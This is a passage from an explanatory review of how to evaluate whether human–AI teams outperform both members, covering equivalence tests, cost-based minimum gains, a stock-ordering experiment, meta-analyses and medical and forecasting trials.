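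If the evaluator first decides how large a gain would matter, a test on a sample can show that the gain is smaller than that, though not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 1 point. One test checks whether the data rule out a gain of 1 point or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a loss of 1 point or more. If both are ruled out, the team and the member are practically equivalent. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1.

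The same interval can also show that an effect is large enough to matter. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context*, a study of a psychological intervention for video-game players, applies both rules. The researchers considered standardised effects between −0.22 and 0.22 too small to matter. The interval for the effect on players' positive feelings was −0.01 to 0.17, so they concluded that any effect was too small to matter. An interval entirely above 0.22 would have shown a worthwhile improvement.

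Someone deciding whether to use a team needs only the upper half of the equivalence test. If the gain is below the minimum, the team isn't worth using, whether its true effect is slightly positive or negative. For example, Shi and colleagues tested whether routing worked better when an AI helped the human raters by splitting each question into subtasks. On 1,936 test items, the routed answers were 0.5 points less accurate with this help than without it, with an interval from −1.7 to +0.6. The difference is not significant, and it doesn't establish equivalence within 1 point, because the loss could be as large as 1.7. But the interval does rule out a gain of 1 point, so an organisation that needed at least that much could drop the subtasks. The routing study's interval doesn't rule out such a gain, because its upper end is 1.8.

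The next table shows how to read an interval for the complementarity effect (the smaller of the team's two gains) when the minimum worthwhile gain is 1 point. The intervals are invented except the last, which is the routing study's estimate.

| 95% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1.2 to 3.0 | The gain is real and worthwhile |
| 0.3 to 2.5 | The gain is real but may be too small |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | The gain is real but too small |
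| −0.6 to 0.7 | There may be no gain, and any gain is too small |
| −1.0 to 1.8 | There may be no gain or a worthwhile one |

A significance test against zero would not distinguish between the last two rows, because neither result is significant. It also would not distinguish among the first three. *Null regions* therefore recommends comparing intervals with a range of negligible effects.

### Setting the minimum worthwhile gain

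In medicine, patients' reports can set the minimum. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers use 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference because that is roughly where patients start to report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal".

For a human–AI team, the minimum can come from the cost of running it. Ferrario and colleagues define

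net gain = gain − λ × cost

where λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement that would justify one unit of cost. They call complementarity efficient when the net gain is positive. Suppose a wrong decision costs £50 and a minute of a person's time costs 50p. A minute then has to prevent at least 1% of an error to pay for itself, so λ is 1 percentage point per minute. A team that needs three extra minutes per case has to gain more than 3 points.

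Ferrario and colleagues suggest that hospitals might set λ high because staff time is scarce there. But medical errors are also serious, which makes each point of accuracy worth more and lowers λ. A hospital with very busy doctors and very serious errors could have almost any value. The evaluator should therefore work out λ for the particular decision before seeing the results, since it is easy afterwards to find a minimum that a favoured team happens to pass.

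A team can outperform both of its members and still fail this test. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory that compares recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. A certified examiner and a speaker-recognition program usually agree, and together they are slightly more accurate than either alone. But the examiner has to document every extra check well enough to defend it in court, and this work delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory can reasonably accept the extra accuracy when it requires little work or delay, without pursuing it in every case.

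Participants in the routing study earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per item, so three answers to one item cost about £2.20. If the rule used people's answers on 1% to 7% of the 952 items, those answers cost roughly £20 to £150, or £5 to £37 for each of the four extra right answers. The true cost would be higher, because the best-scoring rules also use people's confidence and so need human answers to some items on which they end up using the AI's. If the gain is real, this would be expensive for checking trivia but very cheap for catching a dangerous instruction.

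### An average gain across three stock-ordering games

The inventory experiment has the opposite problem. Its average result is highly significant, but the benefit varies from game to game.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 69 participants managed the stock of clothing products whose demand came from real sales data. In each period they saw their stock, past demand and the orders on their way, and decided how many items to order. They earned a fixed profit on every item sold and paid to store the rest. A player's score is the total profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without storing anything, so a score of 1 is practically unreachable.

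Each participant was to play three games, one under each of three arrangements, in random combinations. Under the first, the participant made the decisions with only the ordering formula's recommendation. Under the second, the participant also had the language model's advice. Under the third, the model placed the orders, and the participant could give it written guidance every four periods. Some participants ran out of time, which left 187 scores out of a possible 207. The experimenters also ran the model alone 100 times on each game.

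| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Model with formula, no person | 0.482 |
| Person with formula | 0.466 |
| Person with formula and model's advice | 0.534 |
| Model with formula and person's guidance | 0.464 |

When people had the model's advice, the complementarity effect was 0.0496 (p = 0.0001), an improvement of about 10% over the better member. When the same group of people only guided the same model, the team scored slightly below the model alone, so it showed no complementarity.

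The results for individual games are also mixed. The next table gives the average individual effect in each.

| Game | Delivery | Average individual effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | Immediate | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 |
| Blazer | After one period | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 |
| Trousers | After one period, but a quarter of orders never arrive | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 |

Only the swimwear effect is significantly above zero. If a gain of 0.02 would be worthwhile, the blazer result rules it out, but the trousers result is compatible with a gain more than three times as large. On the blazer, the model beat or matched about 70% of the people who played without it, so most players had a hard benchmark to beat.

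These individual effects may be slightly too low, because luck in single games inflates the players' benchmarks.

Someone who wants to use the team for other products needs to treat the three games as a sample of products. The average of their individual effects is 0.019, and a t-based interval from the three values runs from about −0.06 to 0.09. So although the experiment is strong evidence of an average gain on these games, it is very weak evidence about the team's effect on another product.

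### How many players benefited?

The experimenters also estimated the smallest share of players whose scores the model's advice must have raised, using the spread of scores in the groups with and without the advice.

To see how, pick any score, such as 0.5. Suppose 80% of players score above 0.5 with the model's advice, but only 35% have a benchmark above 0.5. (A player's benchmark is the better of their score without the model and the model's score.) Even if all of that 35% are among the 80%, the other 45% scored above 0.5 with a benchmark of 0.5 or less, so at least 45% of players beat their own benchmark.

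The calculation works for any cut-off t, so the experimenters use the one that gives the largest minimum:

share who benefit ≥ the largest value, over all t, of Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)

Here Fₐ(t) is the share of benchmarks at or below t, and F_b(t) is the share of team scores at or below t. The formula holds whatever the shape of either distribution, and no higher minimum is possible without more information about how individual players' scores are related. It gives 60.5% for swimwear (95% interval 36% to 80.5%), 30.2% for the blazer (12% to 58%) and 35.9% for trousers (15.6% to 66%).

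The estimate can never be negative, because it is the largest difference between the two shares at any cut-off, and both shares are zero at a cut-off below every score. Even if nobody benefits, it will usually be positive, because the formula picks the cut-off where chance differences between the groups most favour the team. Resampling the players doesn't solve this, because every resample also gives zero or more. The fact that all three intervals exclude zero is therefore not good evidence for the experimenters' conclusion that a substantial share of players benefited in every game.

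A rough check shows how large the number can get by chance. The 187 scores are spread over nine combinations of game and arrangement, or about 21 players in each. Suppose the team scores and the benchmarks really have the same distribution, so that the true minimum is zero. With two groups of 21, the chance that the estimate exceeds a share c is approximately

exp(−2c² × (21 × 21) / (21 + 21)) = exp(−21c²)

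This probability falls to 5% when c is about 0.38, so chance alone gives a minimum above 38% about one time in twenty. The average minimum is about 17%. An estimate as high as the swimwear game's 60.5% would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The chance of an estimate as high as the one for trousers is about 7%, and for the blazer about 15%.

This check assumes groups of equal size and scores without ties, but many benchmarks are tied because everyone who scores below the model without its help has the model's score as a benchmark. With ties, there are fewer useful cut-offs to search, so chance produces high values less often. If 70% of players share the same benchmark, as in the blazer game, the 5% mark falls from about 38% to about 30%, almost exactly the estimate of 30.2%. The evidence that some players benefited is therefore strong for swimwear and borderline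 for the blazer. It is probably borderline for trousers too, although the size of the correction there depends on how many players the model beat.

Even a reliable minimum above zero for the share of people who benefited wouldn't show how much they gained or how many others did worse. In the blazer game, at least 30% of players may have benefited while the average player lost a little.

### Restricting the team to some cases

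When a team helps in some situations but not in others, the obvious solution is to use it only where it helps. That requires a way to recognise those situations before the decision is made.

The inventory experiment suggests one. In the trousers game, the formula counted lost orders as still on their way and so recommended ordering too little. The model sometimes accounted for the lost orders and sometimes followed the formula. People working with the model ordered more than it recommended in the later periods, when the missing deliveries had become hard to overlook. A shop could therefore let the model place routine orders and call in a person when a delivery is overdue. The idea is plausible, but it comes from looking at the results, and the experiment didn't test it.

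Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fact-finding questions. The 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong were all simple ones that a person could look up directly, such as the oldest film produced by a particular actor. The AI was better at questions that required linking several facts. A rule based on question type might find more of these cases than one based on the AI's confidence. Confidence is especially unhelpful in deception detection, where the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

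However, when Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written routing rules for other tasks, accuracy fell on average. Some patterns may have been specific to the original questions, and others may have arisen by chance, which becomes more likely as an evaluator examines more types of task separately.

An evaluator should therefore write down the rule for choosing cases, then test the restricted team on new cases. Ferrario and colleagues note that a team can be more accurate overall while making more errors for some groups of people, so the evaluator should also check important groups, even when the average gain is large.

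### Whether one success shows a reliable process

Suppose a team passes every test in one good experiment. Ferrario and colleagues ask how that helps someone who must rely on the team's next decision, such as a patient whose doctor used an AI. Nobody yet knows whether that decision is right, so the patient can't check whether the team has outperformed its members this time.

Their answer uses computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable, meaning it usually gives adequate results for that kind of task. They treat the doctor, the AI and the way they work together as one process. Past complementarity is then evidence that this process is reliable, and the evidence is stronger if the gain was sizeable, lasted, continued when the AI changed and didn't overburden the people.

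On this view, a team can be reliable without complementarity. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, but a doctor who always follows it is perfectly reliable. Complementarity doesn't guarantee reliability either, because a team can beat two poor members and still be poor. The patient also needs evidence about other things, such as whether the doctor has the right training, whether the AI was validated on similar patients, and whether anyone monitors errors and retests the team after an update.

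In one of their examples, a student called Jack does his mathematics homework with a free chatbot. The chatbot often makes mistakes, but Jack regularly catches them by checking intermediate steps and textbooks, and the chatbot sometimes catches his. His classmate Lloyd, who has forgotten to do the homework, has some reason to accept their joint answers. The example is persuasive largely because Jack and the chatbot have a record of correcting each other. If they had done so only once, Lloyd would have much less reason to accept their answers.

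A single success can't establish how regularly a team succeeds. Suppose each new test of a team is independent, and the team passes a fixed but unknown share of such tests. One pass out of one is compatible, at the 95% level, with a team that passes only 5% of the time. Three out of three raises that lower limit to 37%, and ten out of ten raises it to 74%. Passing every test is a strict standard, since even a good team will fail some through bad luck.

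Deciding which process the evidence is about is also difficult. The inventory team succeeded at ordering swimwear with immediate delivery. Whether it succeeds at ordering clothes is much less clear, and nobody has tested it on groceries. All three descriptions fit the same team. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism, and the theory doesn't settle which description to use. An evaluator can at least choose the description that matches the intended use and sample cases from the full range of that use.

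The process can also change after the test, as Jain and colleagues found when AI-gathered evidence largely stopped helping more practised raters.

### Deciding what to do

The decision depends on the minimum worthwhile gain, the interval for the complementarity effect, and whether the gain holds across the cases and people the team will meet. If the law requires a person to decide, the relevant interval is the one for the team's gain over the human alone.

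More data are worth collecting only if they could change the decision. In the routing study, confirming a gain of 0.4 points would take about 24,500 items, but an organisation that needs a gain of at least 1 point does not need that precision. With the same 5% of items discordant, about 3,900 items would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point, and the same chance of ruling out a 1-point gain if the true gain were zero. Until the results are in, the better member alone is the sensible default because it costs less to run than the team.

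| Evidence | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above the minimum, and the gain holds on new cases and for the people and tasks that matter | Adopt the team, and retest it after changes to the AI or the work | A team with an interval from 1.2 to 3.0 points and a minimum of 1 point |
| The whole interval is below the minimum | Use the better member | A team with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 points and a minimum of 1 point |
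| The interval includes gains both above and below the minimum | Collect more data if the answer is worth the cost, and use the better member meanwhile | The routed team of Xu and colleagues, with a minimum of 1 point |
| The gain is worthwhile for a recognisable group of cases but not for the rest | Restrict the team to that group, once a test on new cases confirms the gain | Calling in a person when deliveries are overdue, if new tests support the pattern in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* |

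## What experiments have found so far

In published experiments, human–AI teams have on average done better than people working alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The broadest evidence on systems from the early 2020s is a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers, and kept the 74 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Those papers contain 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, called effect sizes, because many experiments tested several kinds of assistance or used several measures.

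### Putting 370 results on one scale

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others prediction error or the quality of a text. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g:

g = J × (team mean − baseline mean) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. J is a correction factor just below 1 (0.98 with 20 people in each group) that removes an upward bias in small samples. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a team that scores 5 points above its baseline has a g of about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

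The average g was −0.23 against the better member (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) and +0.64 against the human alone (0.53 to 0.74).

These averages come from a three-level model, which allows for the fact that effect sizes from one experiment often share participants:

observed g = overall average + experiment's deviation + effect's deviation within its experiment + sampling error

For complementarity, I², the share of the variation that sampling error doesn't explain, was 97.7%. About three quarters of all the variation was between experiments, and about a quarter was between effects in the same experiment.

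The effects vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular team. The true effects had an estimated variance of 1.19, so their standard deviation is about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average. If they follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are positive. Similarly, of the 315 observed effects that measured accuracy on decision tasks, 140 (44%) were positive, counting any lead over the better member, however small.

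The number of cases in an experiment also affects g, even when the team's gain in accuracy is the same. One experiment used 500 images and another used 15 cases. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 15-case test, chance raises the standard deviation of scores to about 12 points, so a team's 3-point gain gives a g of 0.24. On a 500-case test, the standard deviation is 5.4 points and the same gain gives a g of 0.56.

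Vaccaro and colleagues' weights have a related flaw. As is usual in meta-analyses, the weights reflect variance across participants but not across cases. An experiment in which 200 people judged the same 15 cases would count as precise, even though the measured accuracy of an AI that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points on 15 cases. The meta-analysis also compared each team with whichever of the human or the AI had scored higher. Choosing the higher score inflates the baseline, which makes teams look slightly worse than they are.

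Publication bias probably affects the +0.64 gain over unaided people more than it affects the complementarity result. Smaller experiments showed larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.002), which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for complementarity.

### Which teams did better

The results differed sharply depending on who was better alone.

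| Effects | Number | Team against human alone | Team against better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

Where the human alone outperforms the AI alone, the last two columns both compare the team with the human. Their figures differ slightly because of how the model pools the groups. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed this group separately, both came to 0.39. The positive result for these teams is therefore augmentation, and it counts as complementarity only because the AI was the weaker member.

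In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Advice improved those decisions both where the person was better than the AI and where the AI was better, and the improvement was larger where the AI was better. But when the AI is better, people have to close the whole gap between themselves and the AI before the team can outperform the AI alone. This offers a simpler explanation of the split in results than the hypothesis that stronger people are better at judging when to trust an AI. People must still be using some judgement, since advice from a weaker AI would otherwise make their decisions worse.

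The contrast between task types may have the same cause. Creation tasks, such as writing a summary, had better results than decision tasks (p = 0.006), though their average isn't significantly above zero. On creation tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the human alone by 0.52, which suggests the humans usually outperformed the AI. AI writing has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so the humans' advantage may not have lasted.

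Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made almost no difference to the average effect (−0.25 with explanations, −0.21 without), and showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI that then assessed the patient. The combination was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people who edited AI-written summaries produced slightly worse ones than people who wrote their own. The pooled effect across the three experiments was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

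### The same pattern with generative AI

The average effect rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. That rise did not continue in the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI. In the update, human–AI teams outperformed the human alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but underperformed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from 171 effects in 54 experiments. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20, which is still significant.

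AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. These checks are small, but random extraction errors would be unlikely to reproduce the 2024 pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. A more serious limitation is that the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

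Teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task did better than other teams (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many such characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this result as an idea to test in future experiments.

### Does feedback help?

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 average is so low because most experiments had few trials and no feedback, which gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. To check this, they reanalysed the 370 effects with a Bayesian method that averages over many statistical models, some of which allow for publication bias. The table gives their estimates of g for the team against its better member, with 95% intervals. The estimates are medians, so the differences shown don't exactly equal one estimate minus another.

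| Effects | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

Without explanations, feedback made little difference. The idea behind the second row is plausible, because an explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer, and they learn to discount bad explanations only if they find out which answers were wrong.

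But no study varied feedback at random, so anything else that distinguishes the ten feedback studies could explain the difference. The group with both feedback and explanations is also small, at 24 effects. Berger and colleagues list 137 effects for the feedback studies but include 98 in the analysis, so it is unclear how much each study contributed. They did repeat the analysis, adding each of the characteristics from the 2024 review in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same.

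The 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues is one of the studies with both feedback and explanations. The researchers had another reason to expect complementarity, because they chose the cases so that the AI would be about as accurate as the people.

### An experiment built to allow complementarity

Bansal and colleagues recruited about 1,600 online workers for three tasks. In two, people judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, and in the third they answered LSAT questions. Some had no help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw one of several kinds of explanation. Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone learned after each case whether they had been right. On the review tasks, people earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy and a larger one for exceeding 95%, so copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, would not have earned either bonus.

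The average team beat both the human alone and the model alone in every condition. The table gives the figures from Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis, which pooled the conditions with AI. The table's last column is their estimate for new questions.

| Task | Cases | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Estimated complementarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 50 | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 3.6 points (1.0 to 6.6) |
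| Beer reviews | 50 | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 4.8 points (1.0 to 7.2) |
| LSAT | 20 | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 4.2 points (−2.1 to 9.9) |

Bansal and colleagues used significance tests to compare the kinds of assistance, but inferred complementarity from the averages and their error bars. The reanalysis tested complementarity directly. Based on its intervals, the review tasks meet a standard equivalent to the min test, but the LSAT task does not.

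Adding explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy compared with showing them only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer (p = 0.24). On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's preferred answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong. These results fit poorly with the idea that feedback makes explanations useful, since everyone in the experiment received feedback.

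Workers reported learning different lessons from the feedback. One worker on the book task stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers. A worker on the beer task got several reviews wrong on their own and then followed the AI every time.

The teams' gains over unaided people came from cases the AI got right, where teams scored 6 to 25 points higher, depending on the task. On cases the AI got wrong, they scored 11 to 14 points lower than unaided people. Riedl and Weidmann compared the teams with an ideal rule that uses the AI's answer whenever it is right and an unaided person's answer otherwise. The teams achieved 21% to 38% of the gain this rule would bring.

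Complementarity in this experiment therefore depended on how often the AI was wrong. Based on the published figures, teams on the beer task were right on about 92% of the cases the AI got right and 73% of those it got wrong. If people behaved the same way with a different AI, the team would beat both members only if that AI were between about 54% and 90% accurate. A less accurate AI would mislead people more than it helped them, and a more accurate one would do better alone. Bansal and colleagues had chosen an accuracy of 84% for the AI in the experiment, which is well inside this range.

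### Doctors with language models

In most recent medical trials, the AI has been much stronger than the humans. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. The physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources. The difference was not significant, so the trial did not show augmentation. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

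*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested whether a more structured way of working together would do better. The clinician and a customised version of GPT each assessed the case independently. The AI then wrote a synthesis that listed where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. In one version the clinician saw the AI's opinion first, and in the other the clinician gave their own opinion first.

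Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. Both improvements were highly significant, with intervals of 4.6 to 15 points and 4.0 to 9.6 points. But the AI alone scored 90%, so the complementarity effects were −5 and −8 points. Both teams therefore fail the min test, although neither was significantly worse than the AI alone.

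Trials that compare only people with and without AI can still rule out complementarity. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 points more accurate than unaided physicians (−1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither team passes the min test, whatever the model would have scored alone, because neither significantly outperformed the unaided physicians.

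A human–AI team can do much better than unaided people without doing better than the model alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without it 32.4%. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Most of them probably took that diagnosis from the model. If so, the model alone might have done as well as the students who used it, or better.

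### Forecasts and conversations

Combining people's judgements with a model's afterwards has not reliably worked either. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models predicted how well new ventures would do. Predictions were scored by their rank correlation with outcomes, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67, and no pairing of a human with a model improved on Gemini alone. These teams fail the min test even though picking the best expert after the outcomes were known should have favoured them. Routing improved results for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers but slightly worsened them on average for Shi and colleagues' teams.

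Results are more encouraging in Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset, where people could talk with the model instead of just seeing its answer. Teams with Llama-3.1-8B pass the min test because they scored significantly higher than people alone and about 30 points higher than the model. Teams with GPT-4o would probably pass too. GPT-4o's score on 396 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and if the team's score is at least as precise, its lead of 8 or 9 points is about 2.5 standard errors or more.

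People in this experiment were fairly good at choosing between their own answer and the model's. Riedl and Weidmann examined 1,395 disagreements between the model and people who had answered before consulting it. They added the share of correct initial answers that people kept to the share of correct model answers that people adopted. Someone who always follows the model, never follows it or tosses a coin would score 1, and someone who always chooses correctly would score 2. The total was 1.47 (1.42 to 1.53).

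Riedl and Weidmann also found that people improved on questions the model couldn't solve alone, unlike in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and they attribute this to the conversation. That may be partly right, but the two teams defined the AI's failures differently. Bansal and colleagues' AI showed everyone the same wrong answer. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the model got it right at most half the time, so some people probably got the right answer from the model anyway.

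The table compares teams helped by a language model, including the stock-ordering teams from *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. The team scores from Riedl and Weidmann are approximate.

| Experiment | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Min test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI first | 75% | 90% | 85% | Fails |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI second | 75% | 90% | 82% | Fails |
| Riedl and Weidmann, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 39% | 71.5% | Passes |
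| Riedl and Weidmann, GPT-4o | 55.5% | 71% | 79.5% | Probably passes |
| *AI Agents for Inventory Control* | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.534 | Passes |

In both the medical trial and the experiment with GPT-4o, the AI scored about 15 points higher than the people, so that gap can't explain why only the team with GPT-4o outperformed its AI. The room for improvement might explain it, since GPT-4o was 29 points short of a perfect score and the medical AI was only 10 points short. To beat the medical AI, the clinicians would have had to find its few mistakes without overruling many of its correct diagnoses.
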